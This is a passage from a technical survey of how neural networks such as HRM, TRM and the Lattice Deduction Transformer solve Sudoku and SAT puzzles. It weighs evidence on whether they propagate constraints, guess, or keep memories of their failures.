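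The paper says its tools can recover an "end-to-end algorithmic account", but that claim is too strong because the paper traces only naked singles. It doesn't explain how the network finds hidden singles, chooses a guess or recognises a dead end. The network has to find the cells with the fewest options to imitate the solver's guesses, and it has to detect dead ends, such as a cell with no options. Neurons for these tasks might look much like the 91, but with a different threshold. The training text, like other plain records of backtracking, contains no conflict analysis.

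### What the solver's records provide

The solver behind Kniazev and Fijalkow's training text fills every naked single (a cell with only one option left) before it does anything else. To predict the solver's next move, the network has to find such a cell, so it is not very surprising that training produced a naked-single detector for every cell.

The organisation by group is better evidence of something the network learned on its own. The records never include lists of options or any reference to boxes. Even rows and columns are implicit, because "row 7, column 4 is 5" is a single token with no built-in connection to other tokens for row 7.

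It is less clear whether a network would learn the same circuit without a solver's records. Shah and colleagues' model solved 87% of puzzles when they trained it on cells in the solver's order. The same architecture solved only 7.2% when it had to fill cells from top left to bottom right, and about 1% when the training order was random. When the solver pointed out the easiest cell at each step, the random-order model's accuracy rose only from about 52% of cells to 55%, so that model had apparently not learned to apply even simple eliminations reliably.

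These failures don't show that a solver's records are necessary. When cells are filled in a fixed or random order, the next cell may depend on a long chain of deductions that the network would have to complete in a single pass. A network that could learn to eliminate digits from one cell might still fail because it has too few layers for that chain. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not look for their circuit in models of other sizes or in models trained on records without backtracking.

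## Recurrent puzzle solvers: deduction or repeated guessing

Networks can also learn to solve hard Sudoku from only puzzles and finished grids if they run the same few layers many times. The best-known examples are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and its simpler successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Both fill in the whole grid at once and write no intermediate text, so any elimination of candidate digits has to happen in their hidden states. Researchers who have examined those states disagree about whether the networks work towards the answer or keep guessing until they find it.

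### One small network, run many times

HRM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 27 million parameters. It keeps two vectors for every cell, one belonging to a low-level state and one to a high-level state. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, describe how it updates them:

1. A four-layer transformer updates the low-level state, using the puzzle and the high-level state. It does this twice.
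2. Another four-layer transformer updates the high-level state, using the low-level state.
3. HRM repeats steps 1 and 2, and then an output layer reads a digit for every cell from the high-level state.

These six updates form a *segment*, which amounts to 24 layers. HRM runs up to 16 segments on a puzzle and carries both states from each segment to the next. Training compares the grid from every segment with the correct solution, but adjusts the weights using only the last update of each state. The training data contains no order for filling the cells, no guesses and no dead ends.

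TRM does both jobs with one two-layer network. The network refines a working state several times, then uses the result to update an answer state (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*). For Sudoku, a TRM segment runs the network 21 times, which amounts to 42 layers. In a Sudoku example from *Less is More* (2025), which introduced TRM, the answer state decodes to an almost complete grid, while the working state decodes to a jumble of digits.

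The usual test is Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles. The networks train on 1,000 of them, each with 1,000 altered copies. HRM solves 55.0% of the test puzzles and TRM solves 87.4%.

Repetition seems to matter much more than having two levels. Rodrigues and Kang trained several networks of about HRM's size on the same data. A transformer that made a single pass solved at most 0.4% of 500 test puzzles, while one that ran its eight layers 16 times solved 51.4%, slightly more than HRM. This result is consistent with the depth limits described earlier, but a network could use the extra passes for one long chain of deductions or for many separate attempts.

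### A flat error, then a sudden solution

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, measured HRM's error after every segment. The average error over the test puzzles falls smoothly. In a single puzzle, the error usually drops quickly to a fairly low value and stays there for many segments, then either falls to zero almost instantly or never reaches zero. The average is smooth because HRM solves different puzzles at different times.

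Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing whole answers, rather than values for single variables. The flat stretch in the error is good evidence against slow elimination, because as a network rules out wrong digits for a cell, the score of the right digit should rise and the error should fall even before the cell is settled. HRM could be eliminating digits in its low-level state, which the output layer doesn't read, but the results would have to stay there for many segments.

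The sudden finish is less informative because Ren and Liu's curves can't distinguish a lucky guess at the whole answer from a good guess followed by propagation. A segment has enough layers for about twenty rounds of propagation, and a measurement at the end of the segment would miss all of them. A solver that makes one good guess also finishes suddenly, as in most of the random puzzles that Giannoulis and colleagues used.

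Ren and Liu also looked at where HRM's state goes during the flat stretch. In some puzzles it settles, or almost settles, on a wrong grid. They studied one such puzzle in detail by starting HRM from many different states. When it started closer to the right fixed point, it reached the correct grid in one or two segments. When it started closer to the wrong one, it stayed there for many segments or for good. (HRM's updates are deterministic, so it can't leave an exact fixed point. If it eventually leaves, it must have been drifting slowly.)

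They then counted rule violations in the grids that these states decode to. For each row, column and box, the count includes every extra copy of a digit, so a row with three 5s adds 2. The wrong fixed point was a shallow local minimum of this count. On a straight line from it to the correct fixed point, the count rose slightly before falling to zero.

A relaxation would get stuck in the same way, and NeuroSAT, a recurrent network trained on SAT, raises a similar question. But this is a single example, and Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises the count. Training also rewards nearly correct grids, which tend to break few rules whatever method produced them.

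It is also unclear how many failures involve a wrong fixed point. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives computer-assisted certificates for 51 selected cases in small networks trained on 4×4 Sudoku, where changing how strongly the input acts on the network removes a wrong fixed point. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) reports that a recurrent network whose state is a set of probabilities for each cell settles on a stable but wrong grid for a few puzzles.

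In HRM and TRM, though, most failures look more like wandering. Rodrigues and Kang followed HRM on 107 puzzles it failed and found that its state generally kept oscillating. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* reports the same for TRM, even after 512 segments. The state can also move in a loop, as Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) show in *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* for a related network whose answer to a maze alternates between right and wrong as the state cycles.

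### Puzzles that are too easy

The clearest evidence against general deduction comes from trivial puzzles. Ren and Liu took finished grids and blanked out one row, or just one cell. A single blank cell needs only one elimination step, because its row already contains the other eight digits. HRM often found the right answer in the first segments and then changed it to a wrong one. It kept its answer stable on only about 75% of these puzzles, and it got some puzzles with one blank cell wrong in every segment. It can also change the given digits, because nothing in its design keeps them fixed.

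Ren and Liu blame the training data, which contained very hard puzzles and finished grids but nothing in between. When they added partly solved copies of the training puzzles, these failures disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. So HRM's architecture can handle easy puzzles, but the original network had not learned a rule that worked however many cells were filled.

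### What varied attempts add

If HRM is guessing, more varied guesses should help. Ren and Liu first changed the labels of the digits, for example by swapping 3s and 7s. They ran HRM on nine relabelled versions of each puzzle, translated the answers back, and took a majority vote among the runs in which HRM had signalled that it was finished. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%.

Propagation makes the same deductions whatever the digits are called, so if HRM only propagated, it would succeed or fail on all nine versions together, and voting would gain nothing. Unfamiliar labels don't explain the difference, because the training data included relabelled puzzles. But the result doesn't rule out a network that propagates and then guesses, because its guesses might change after relabelling.

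Voting across ten versions of HRM saved during training raised accuracy to 64.2%, and adding relabelling raised it to 85.4%. Ren and Liu's best result, 96.9%, also needed the partly solved training puzzles. More varied guessing therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the improvement.

Other recurrent networks also benefit from several attempts. According to Glass and colleagues, *Speed is Confidence* (2026) reaches 97% on Sudoku-Extreme by running several TRMs and taking the answer from whichever finishes first. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) reaches 99.8% by starting a similar network from many random states and picking the run that settles best. The extra starts help only once each run has enough steps, so each attempt must involve a fair amount of computation.

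*Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) keeps the puzzle fixed and varies only the starting state. On hard puzzles, fractal boundaries separate the starting states that lead to different outcomes, so a tiny change to the starting state can change the answer. An ideal propagator would not be this sensitive, because the clues alone would determine which options it removes.

### Violations that a probe can read

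By contrast, Rodrigues and Kang call HRM's method "constraint-aware iterative refinement", meaning that HRM holds a draft solution and keeps improving it.

Their best evidence for a draft comes from interventions on the high-level state. Setting this state to zero for one segment lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 percentage points in the first segment and 26.0 in the last. Zeroing the low-level state for one segment lowered it by less than a point. When they replaced the high-level state with one from a different puzzle, accuracy fell by about 61 points in the fifth segment and 67 in the last, and the output moved towards the other puzzle's grid.

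HRM still received the original clues after the swap, so it apparently doesn't start over from the clues in each segment. An elimination process could fail to recover for another reason, since it never restores options that the other puzzle's clues removed.

The evidence that HRM represents constraints is weaker. Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes to detect whether the digit currently in a cell also appears elsewhere in its row, column or box. The probes' accuracy rose from about 74% in the first segment to between 87.5% and 88.3% in the last, but they give no baseline for these figures. Another of their probes, for whether a cell's digit is correct, scored 82.5%. HRM gets 81.8% of cells right, so always answering "correct" would do about as well on similar puzzles. Most cells probably break no rule by the end, so the violation probes may also have improved less than their accuracy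 suggests.

The three violation probes also point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. They may be detecting a general signal that something is wrong with a cell, possibly low confidence. In the transformer that Kniazev and Fijalkow studied, by contrast, each digit had separate directions for different rows, columns and boxes.

Rodrigues and Kang then deleted the probe directions from HRM's activations, which had about as little effect on its answers as deleting random directions. HRM may not use this information, or it may hold the information in several directions at once. Probes for the same violation trained from different random seeds had an average cosine of only about 0.71, so deleting one direction might leave enough of the information for the network to use. Training a new probe after the deletion would show whether the information was still there.

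They also tried a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of correct cells by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.40. Removing the 16 most active features lowered it by 3.08 points, compared with 2.13 for 16 random ones, but this difference disappeared or reversed in larger sets. None of the features clearly specialised in violations, naked singles or hidden singles.

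Removing 50 random features did as much damage as removing the 50 most active, and Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM spreads its computation across the whole state. The equal damage may have a simpler explanation. Of the 2,048 features, 704 never activated and another 1,095 activated less than 0.1% of the time, so a random set of 50 would contain only about six that were active more often. It is surprising that removing so few of these did as much damage.

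But both experiments also replaced HRM's activation with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, and much of the damage could come from that. The same problem could explain the losses of 29.64 and 29.63 points in a version of HRM trained with gradients through every update in a segment. Using the copy with no features removed would measure how much damage it does alone.

### Two readings of the same network

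The two accounts conflict less than their names suggest:

| Observation | Does repeated guessing explain it? | Does gradual refinement explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The average error falls smoothly | Yes, if puzzles finish at different times | Yes |
| The error in one puzzle stays flat, then drops | Yes | Not without a further assumption |
| Relabelling and voting solve more puzzles | Yes | Only if refinement can get stuck |
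| A state from a later segment works slightly better in an earlier one | Yes, if HRM has solved more puzzles by then | Yes |
| Another puzzle's state redirects the answer | Not if each guess starts afresh | Yes |
| Violations become easier to read over time | It makes no clear prediction | Yes, but HRM may not use them |

Much of the disagreement comes from averaging. Rodrigues and Kang's accuracy curves average over hundreds of puzzles, so they would rise smoothly even if every puzzle were solved in one jump. Ren and Liu looked at single puzzles, where the jumps are visible.

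*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* finds a jump in the hidden state as well. Its main experiments ran TRM on 1,000 hard puzzles for 512 segments instead of the usual 16. The version with attention solved 283 of the puzzles only after segment 16. In the segment where it solved each one, the answer state changed by a median of 88% of its size, compared with 24% in the segment before. For almost all of these puzzles, this was the largest change so far. This is hard to reconcile with steady refinement all the way to the answer, unless the refinement speeds up greatly at the end.

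The results don't fit the simplest version of guessing either, in which every segment has the same chance of solving any unsolved puzzle. The number of unsolved puzzles would then shrink by a fixed percentage with each segment. TRM had 408 puzzles left after segment 16 and solved 68 of them by segment 32. At that rate, only one or two would have remained at segment 512, but there were 125. TRM's chance of success must therefore differ between puzzles or fall in later segments.

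A mixture of the two accounts seems most plausible. The network improves a draft until the draft stops getting better, then its state wanders until it is close enough to the solution for the network to complete the grid quickly. The experiments don't show whether that last stage uses propagation, or whether the network stores any information about why an earlier draft failed, which it would need to learn anything like a nogood.

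### Do leftover scores count as options?

If TRM eliminates digits, its output scores might show which ones it still considers possible. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* tests something close to this with the backtracking search described earlier, which recovered 223 solutions that TRM's normal output missed. Its success depended heavily on how many of TRM's highest-scoring digits it could use for each blank cell:

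| Digits allowed per blank cell | Puzzles solved, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 531 |
| 2 | 533 |
| 3 | 537 |
| 4 | 754 |
| 9 | 1,000 |

With nine digits allowed, the search makes no use of TRM and solves every puzzle by itself. With four, it solves all but 246 puzzles, which are exactly those where TRM ranks the right digit fifth or lower in at least one blank cell.

Propagation from the clues never removes a digit that belongs to the solution. If the top four digits were the only options TRM had left for a cell, it would have made an invalid elimination in all 246 of these puzzles, unless it was following a wrong guess. But the cut-off of four is arbitrary. If a cell still had six options, ranking the correct digit fifth would not be a mistake. The cut-off was also chosen on the same 1,000 puzzles, so the figure of 223 may be somewhat better than it would be on new puzzles.

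The scores didn't save much work on a typical puzzle either. The median search visited 59 partial grids whether it could use four digits per cell or all nine. These puzzles have 55 to 60 blank cells, so most searches hardly backtracked. The 223 recovered solutions show that TRM's scores often keep the right digits among the four candidates, but not that the scores did much of the pruning.

If TRM's scores represent option sets, and not just how likely each digit is, the scores in each cell should show a gap between the digits that propagation leaves open and those it rules out. The Lattice Deduction Transformer avoids this uncertainty because its designers built explicit option sets into it.

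Another complication is that the search used scores from segment 16, when TRM had not finished with many of the puzzles. In a separate run, the same network had 479 puzzles still unsolved at that point and solved 206 of them by segment 512. The scores may therefore come from answers that TRM would later revise, and the correct digits could still move up in later segments.

### Signs of propagation over time

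Propagation should never restore an option between guesses. HRM and TRM break this pattern at least occasionally. HRM replaces correct digits with wrong ones in nearly finished grids. The TRM with attention solved 875 of the 1,000 puzzles at some point, but in 16 of those it lost the solution and later found it again. Each puzzle has only one solution, so in those 16 at least one digit went from right to wrong and back. The maze network whose answers alternate is an even clearer case. But these reversals don't rule out propagation in between, and the final digits are a poor record of it because the output must contain a digit for every cell.

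Once TRM has solved a puzzle, it is usually very stable. The other 859 solutions never changed, and a version of TRM without attention kept all 919 it found. In the version with attention, a small perturbation to a solved state in its most sensitive direction grew about 28-fold in one segment but shrank to about a tenth of its original size after 16. In the version without attention, the perturbation was still almost twice its original size after 16 segments.

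However, training can produce this stability without propagation, because it rewards the right grid after every segment. Unsolved puzzles are more revealing, because the state of a network that only propagated would stop changing once it ran out of deductions. At segment 16, TRM's working state was still changing by about 76% of its size per segment on puzzles that TRM solved only later, compared with 2.5% on puzzles it had already solved.

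If the network is deducing, the number of segments it needs should also grow with the length of the chain of deductions. More segments do solve more puzzles. Glass and colleagues' single-state TRM failed on 14.9% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles after 8 segments, 8.8% after 16, 5.2% after 32 and 3.3% after 64. Both long deductions and repeated attempts would produce this pattern.

*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* compares the solving time with each puzzle's difficulty, rated by how often a conventional solver had to backtrack. Harder puzzles were solved slightly earlier, though the relationship is very weak. The puzzles that TRM with attention never solved had a median of 20 backtracks, compared with 27 for those it solved within 16 segments. This counts against the idea that TRM searches as a conventional solver does, since such a search would take longer on harder puzzles. The result provides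 little evidence about chain length, because a puzzle can need many backtracks with short chains between them, or a long chain and no backtracks.

Easier puzzles finish sooner. On 100 ordinary Sudokus, TRM without attention solved 66 in the first segment, and both versions solved all 100 within 16 segments. A network that applied one round of propagation per layer could complete most chains in an ordinary Sudoku within one 42-layer segment. Segment counts are therefore too coarse to reveal chain length in these puzzles, and a researcher would need to look at the updates within each segment.

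Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, works at a finer scale, with a network that runs a single layer up to 18 times. Sapunov added *memory tokens*, extra positions that don't correspond to any cell and that the network can use as scratch space. The network solved about 57% of Sudoku-Extreme with eight memory tokens, but never more than 5% without any.

Networks with more memory also used fewer passes. When training penalised extra passes, a network with eight memory tokens averaged 11.6 passes and one with 32 averaged 10.3, at almost the same accuracy, though Sapunov trained only one network of each size. If each pass applied one round of propagation over the cells, extra memory should not reduce the number of passes. The network might use the extra memory to combine several deductions, or for something else. The number of passes depends on the network's memory as well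 as the puzzle, so it does not directly measure chain length.

Sapunov labels some of the attention heads "constraint propagators" because their attention patterns follow the rows, columns and boxes of the grid. These patterns don't establish that the heads propagate constraints, since other solving methods need much the same connections.

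## Networks given explicit option sets or a memory of failures

HRM and TRM keep any options they have in a hidden state, so researchers have to infer them from scores. A network can instead receive an explicit table of options and return a smaller one, which shows what it has ruled out. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network, the Lattice Deduction Transformer (LDT). The lattice is the set of all possible option tables, ordered by how much each one rules out. LDT looks much more like a constraint solver than HRM or TRM does, but it can delete an option without having deduced anything.

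### A table that only shrinks

For Sudoku, the table has 729 on/off entries, one for each digit in each cell. LDT repeats the following step:

1. A transformer reads the table and gives each open option a score between 0 and 1. It also gives the whole grid a conflict score.
2. LDT deletes every option that scores below 0.1.
3. If the conflict score is above 0.6, or a cell has no options left, LDT starts again from the clues.
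4. If every cell has exactly one option, LDT returns the grid as its answer.
5. Otherwise, it guesses. It picks a random cell with several options and keeps only the digit that the transformer rates highest.

LDT makes 64 of these attempts at each puzzle in parallel. It randomly relabels the digits and rotates or reflects the board before each step and reverses these changes afterwards, so the attempts soon diverge.

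Only the table passes from one step to the next, but within each step the transformer runs its four layers 16 times, for a total of 64 layers of computation. A version that ran them only once per step solved 48% of the test puzzles, compared with 99.9% for the normal version after the same number of training steps. Much of the repeated work therefore happens inside the step, where the options are as hidden as in HRM.

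### A target that goes beyond propagation

For each table, Davis and colleagues find the known solutions that the table still allows. They train the transformer to keep every option that appears in at least one of those solutions, and to signal a conflict if the table allows none of them.

The earlier problem with x = y and y = z has two solutions, all true and all false. At the start, the target keeps both values for every variable. Once x is set to true, only one solution remains, so the target deletes "false" for y and z. Bessiere showed that finding these exact option sets is NP-hard in general, but they are easy to compute during training because the solutions are already known.

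A Sudoku has only one solution, so from the first step the target is the finished grid. If a cell could hold 3 or 8 and the answer is 3, the transformer should delete the 8 immediately, even if a human solver would need several guesses to rule it out. Davis and colleagues note that an ideal version of this operation would solve any puzzle in one step.

The training also doesn't distinguish impossible digits from unlikely ones. It penalizes deleting a correct digit eight times as heavily as keeping a wrong one. With that ratio and a cut-off of 0.1, a perfectly calibrated network would delete any digit with less than about a 1.4% chance of being correct, whether a rule excluded the digit or the network had only learned that such digits are usually wrong.

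### Guessing on hard puzzles

LDT has about 800,000 parameters and trains on 1,000 puzzles. It solved 99.988% of the 422,786 Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles within 1,000 rounds of search and 99.999% within 10,000. Three trained networks gave a total of 4 wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts. In all other attempts, they either solved the puzzle or gave no answer.

The first step alone solved only 2.5% of these puzzles after 1,000 training steps and 10.9% after 4,000, and the rest needed guesses. Over the same period, the median number of steps per puzzle, counted as if LDT made its attempts one after another, fell from 1,142 to 162. Better deletions therefore replaced much of the guessing.

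Two of Davis and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the deletions are not ordinary propagation. In one, they let the transformer make several passes over the table before each guess. Extra passes can't harm a true propagator, which either finds another valid deletion or stops. Two or four passes made no clear difference, but repeating until nothing changed lowered accuracy by 0.24 percentage points. The share of deletions that removed a correct digit rose from 1.8% to 2.9%. (Some of these followed a wrong guess, after which even a perfect propagator may delete correct digits.)

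In the other experiment, Davis and colleagues trained LDT without the conflict score, and it returned a wrong grid for 300 of 409 puzzles. Each puzzle has only one solution, so every wrong grid breaks a rule. If a row contained two 5s, propagation would delete each because of the other and leave a cell empty, which LDT would treat as a conflict. The deletions evidently didn't enforce the rules this thoroughly, and normally the conflict score has to reject the bad grids. That part of LDT resembles proposing complete answers and testing them, although the network might have learned stricter deletions if it had been trained to rely on them.

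They also tried returning to an earlier guess after a conflict instead of restarting. Returning to the latest guess reduced accuracy from 99.9% to 79.5%, or to 99.0% if LDT also excluded the digit that had failed. Returning to a random earlier guess and excluding its digit worked as well as restarting and needed about a fifth fewer network calls. None of these versions recorded why a guess had failed.

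### One pass on small boards

In *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, Komissarov (2026) rebuilt LDT to find out what a better search would add. The rebuilt version checks every completed grid against the rules before returning it, whereas LDT relies on its own conflict score. After a conflict, the rebuilt version goes back to the latest guess that still has an untried digit. Its parallel attempts share a list of completed grids that failed the check, and an attempt that reaches a listed grid treats it as a conflict.

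Komissarov first tested this on 180 Sudokus, each with a 6×6 board and 20 clues. A single pass of the transformer left exactly one digit in every blank cell. All 180 grids were correct, so no search was needed.

Another 180 puzzles had only 14 clues, fewer than any in training. The network solved 137 of them. For each puzzle, Komissarov checked whether the first pass had deleted a digit that belonged to the solution:

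| First pass | Puzzles solved | Puzzles failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept every correct digit | 137 | 0 |
| Deleted at least one correct digit | 0 | 43 |

The zero in the bottom row is inevitable because the table never regains an option, and restarting doesn't help because the same network makes the same deletions from the same clues. The zero in the top row is more informative because it means that no puzzle that survived the first pass failed later from a bad guess or a missed conflict. Two more training runs gave the same pattern, with 49 and 38 failures.

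The network also made mistakes with high confidence. Even after the cut-off for deletion was lowered from 0.1 to 0.02, 43 puzzles still lost a digit needed for the solution.

Komissarov concludes that the network predicts the whole answer in one shot. Filling the grid in one pass is weak evidence for this, because a network that propagated correctly could also do it for many of these puzzles. Each pass amounts to 40 layers, enough for many rounds of propagation, and an ordinary solver needed no guesses on at least half of the puzzles. The wrong deletions are better evidence, because valid propagation would never have made them.

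Another weakness of the 6×6 test is that the network could have learned to recognise the solutions. There are only about fifty essentially different 6×6 solutions, and every test solution was a relabelled or rearranged version of one in training.

### A record of failures that solved nothing more

Komissarov's search saved work on the 14-clue puzzles. With restarts and no list of failed grids, the network produced 74,864 completed grids that failed the check, many of them repeats. Backtracking and the shared list together cut this to 50, but the network solved the same 137 puzzles, because the solutions to the other 43 were no longer in the table.

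The list would be a weak memory even if the solution were still available. Six digits can fill the 22 blank cells of a 14-clue puzzle in about 10¹⁷ ways, and each listed grid excludes only one of them. A learned clause that forbids a particular pair of digits in two particular cells would exclude one thirty-sixth of them.

The network can't easily learn such clauses. Conflict analysis requires knowing which constraint forced each deletion, and, as Komissarov points out, a neural network's deletions come with no such explanation. The network may also delete a correct digit. If that caused a conflict, a solver's method of analysis could produce a clause that excluded the solution.

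### Deletions that depend on the digits' names

Relabelling the digits let the network solve all 43 puzzles it had failed, without retraining. Komissarov ran each pass several times with different digit labels, translated the results back to the original digits, and kept an option if any run had kept it.

| Runs combined in each pass | Puzzles that lost a correct digit in the first pass | Accuracy |
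|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 76.1% |
| 4 | 9 | 100% |
| 8 | 3 | 100% |

The network could still solve the last few puzzles because it drew new labels for every pass, so a later pass could keep the digit that an earlier one had deleted. Repeating the pass with the same labels left all 43 errors in place. Rearranging rows and columns without renaming digits reduced the number of affected puzzles from 43 to 27.

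The wrong deletions therefore depended on the digits' names, which don't affect propagation. They probably came from associations with particular digits that the network learned in training. Relabelling had also helped HRM, where it may have changed the network's guesses, but here it affects the first pass, before any guess.

Training on relabelled puzzles had a similar effect. Without relabelling, the rebuilt network solved at most one of 180 test puzzles in each of three training runs on 9×9 boards with 25 clues. It still settled nearly every cell in the first pass, but only about 59% of them correctly. When Komissarov relabelled the digits at random during training, the network solved 96.5% of the puzzles on average. The first pass then settled about 95% of the cells, almost always correctly. None of the 9×9 test solutions was a disguised version of a training solution, so the network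 can't have succeeded by recognising solutions it had seen in training.

Davis and colleagues found the same weakness on harder puzzles. A version of LDT trained without relabelled or rotated boards solved 31.6% of Sudoku-Extreme when it kept the original labels and orientation at test time, and 96.5% when it changed them at every step.

The two studies disagree more about how much the loop matters. Most Sudoku-Extreme puzzles require guesses, so Komissarov's claim that the loop is idle applies only to easier boards. Boards larger than those in training also seem to need the loop. Davis and colleagues trained LDT on a hexagonal form of Sudoku with six to eight hexagons, then tested it on puzzles with nine and ten. It solved 99.4% of the test puzzles with search, but only 78.9% when it had to answer after one call.

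The table is poor evidence of deduction, however the network solves a puzzle. Readable options, and deleted options that never return between guesses, would normally count as signs of propagation. But LDT would show both even if its transformer deleted options at random, so researchers have to test the deletions directly.

### Elimination on an unfamiliar board

Komissarov also trained a single network on 4×4 and 6×6 boards and tested it on 9×9 boards. The network's attention heads received information about which cells shared a row, column or box, instead of fixed positions it could memorise.

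Across 512 partly solved states, 97.7% of the options the network deleted in one pass were wrong. This accuracy is less impressive than it seems because ordinary propagation from the settled cells accounts for 98.3% of all the correct eliminations available in these states. Among the options that propagation could not remove, only 33% of the network's deletions were correct.

This is the best evidence in the study that the network learned something like propagation, since it can't have memorised patterns from 9×9 boards. But it missed about 40% of the correct eliminations, nearly all of which propagation would have found. It might have learned only to cross off digits already present in a row, column or box, without following the consequences. Komissarov compared a single pass with the total, and did not test whether eliminations that needed longer chains came later in the computation.

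The conflict score did not transfer to 9×9 boards, where it was no better than chance at distinguishing valid states from corrupted ones, perhaps because it summarises the whole board while elimination depends only on neighbouring cells.

### Graph colouring, where the loop has work to do

The one-pass pattern disappears when there are no clues. Komissarov trained the network to colour the 40 vertices of a random graph with three colours, so that no two linked vertices had the same colour. At the start, every vertex can have any colour, because swapping two colours, such as red and green, throughout a valid colouring gives another valid colouring. The network therefore can't correctly delete any colour from a vertex's options until it has made a guess.

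After the first pass, only 1.4% of vertices had a single colour left, and the network then alternated between guesses and deletions. Backtracking now helped as well, solving 0.3, 4.5 and 3.8 percentage points more than restarting in three training runs (an average of 2.9) on graphs with an average of three links per vertex. Overall accuracy was low, however, ranging from about 5% to 32% across runs. At an average of 3.5 links or more, the standard network solved nothing, while an ordinary backtracking solver typically took about a millisecond.

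The training target probably explains much of this. These graphs have too many solutions to list, so Komissarov used a sample of up to 12, which trains the network to delete any possible colour missing from the sample. If the network colours one vertex, about four of the 12 solutions will still agree with it. At a distant vertex, a possible colour will be missing from all four about a fifth of the time.

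Better samples did help. At four links per vertex, using 48 solutions raised accuracy from zero to about 15%, while twelve times as much search raised it to at most 1.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Komissarov is the study's only author and used small problems throughout. AI agents designed the experiments, wrote the code and drafted the paper under Komissarov's direction, and Komissarov did not review all the code line by line. The check on final answers is more reliable, since a separately written checker agreed with it on all 25,231 test cases. That comparison doesn't cover the analysis of the first pass, though the repeated training runs make a chance result unlikely.

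### Keeping a tally of broken rules

A network can remember failures by keeping a running total of violations for each constraint, without storing failed grids or learned clauses. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, He and Wu (2026) propose that brain circuits do this and push harder to fix the constraints that stay broken. They built a Sudoku solver to test the idea.

Every cell in this solver always holds one digit rather than a set of options, so the whole state is a candidate solution, usually a wrong one. The solver gets its rules by counting patterns in 1,000 solved grids, which yields 243 group rules, such as "row 7 contains exactly one 5", and 7,290 forbidden pairs, such as 5s in two cells of the same row. Each rule and pair has its own tally.

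The solver visits the blank cells in random order and gives each one the digit with the highest total score. Suppose a cell in row 7 holds a 5, the row has another 5 further along, and it has no 3. Changing the cell to 3 would clash with one 3 in its column and another in its box. If nothing moved for one sweep of the board, the scores would be roughly:

| Contribution to the score | Keep the 5 | Change to 3 |
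|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty for clashes | −1 | −2 |
| Tally for that digit in row 7 | −3 | +3 |
| Tally for the pair of 5s | −1 | 0 |
| Total | −5 | +1 |

With the fixed penalties alone, the cell would keep its 5 forever. The tallies make the cell change its value, which creates two new clashes and starts new tallies. Old tallies slowly fade. The solver stops once no cell has changed for ten sweeps and no tally is rising.

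It solved all 422,786 Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, 99.99% of them within two million cell updates. On a sample of 1,000 puzzles, He and Wu removed or replaced the tallies:

| Memory of violations | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of tally | 100% |
| Group tallies only | 91.8% |
| Pair tallies only | 62.5% |
| Random noise instead of tallies | 24.2% |
| None | 0% |

Random noise also moves the solver out of dead ends, so the gap between 24.2% and 100% suggests that it matters which rules have been broken and for how long.

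### Tallies, clause weights and learned clauses

Local search solvers have used a similar method for decades. They start with a complete assignment and change one variable at a time to reduce the number of broken constraints. When no change helps, solvers that use clause weighting give more weight to the constraints still broken, so that a different change becomes worthwhile. He and Wu describe this as the closest classical relative of their solver. Some versions also move the weights back towards their average, much as the tallies fade.

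Breakout, a weighting method from 1993, solved only 37.3% of the same 1,000 puzzles with the same rules and a limit of two million updates. The group tallies used by He and Wu can also attract a missing digit, as with the 3 in row 7, which may explain part of the difference. But He and Wu tested only one setting of breakout, so the result is weak evidence about clause weighting in general.

A tally and a learned clause record different things about a failure. In the earlier SAT example, x6 and x7 could not both be true, and conflict analysis traced the problem back to x2 and x4. A tally would increase on the constraint between x6 and x7, the constraint that was violated. If x2 were true in a later attempt, the learned clause would rule out x4 immediately. With only the tally, nothing would count against x4 until x6 and x7 conflicted again, though the larger tally would then help the solver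 leave that state sooner.

Tallies can still show which rules can't be satisfied. When He and Wu added one contradictory clue to a Sudoku, the tallies for a row and a box that the clue had overfilled kept rising steadily. These tallies didn't identify a combination of guesses to avoid.

Inside a trained network, tallies would appear as activations that grow while a particular rule stays broken and fade after it is satisfied. He and Wu built their tallies into the solver rather than finding them in activations. To look for tallies in another network, a researcher could take two runs that had reached the same grid by different routes and swap their activations. If each run's next changes to the grid then followed the other run's history of violations, the network would have a memory of its failures, though not necessarily a learned clause.

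## Networks trained on SAT: trying every assignment and optimising a relaxation

He and Wu's Sudoku solver always holds a complete answer and repairs it. NeuroSAT, a recurrent network trained only to predict whether a formula has a solution, seems to have learned something similar by itself. A small transformer trained on easier formulas learned the simpler method of testing every possible assignment at once. Propagation handles formulas of this kind very well, so the transformer could have learned to use that instead.

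### Formulas that propagation settles quickly

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, trained a two-layer transformer on formulas of ten two-literal clauses, with up to five variables, x0 to x4. The network took a formula as text and predicted one more token, which stood for "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". After training on 1.2 million formulas, half of them satisfiable, it classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

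Two-literal clauses make SAT much easier. If one literal of a clause is false, the other has to be true, so each guess sets off a chain of forced values. If the chain ends without a conflict, it has satisfied every clause it touched, and the solver never needs to reconsider that guess. The first formula in the test set includes these six clauses:

- x1, or x4
- x1, or not x4
- not x0, or not x1
- x0, or x2
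- x0, or x3
- not x2, or not x3

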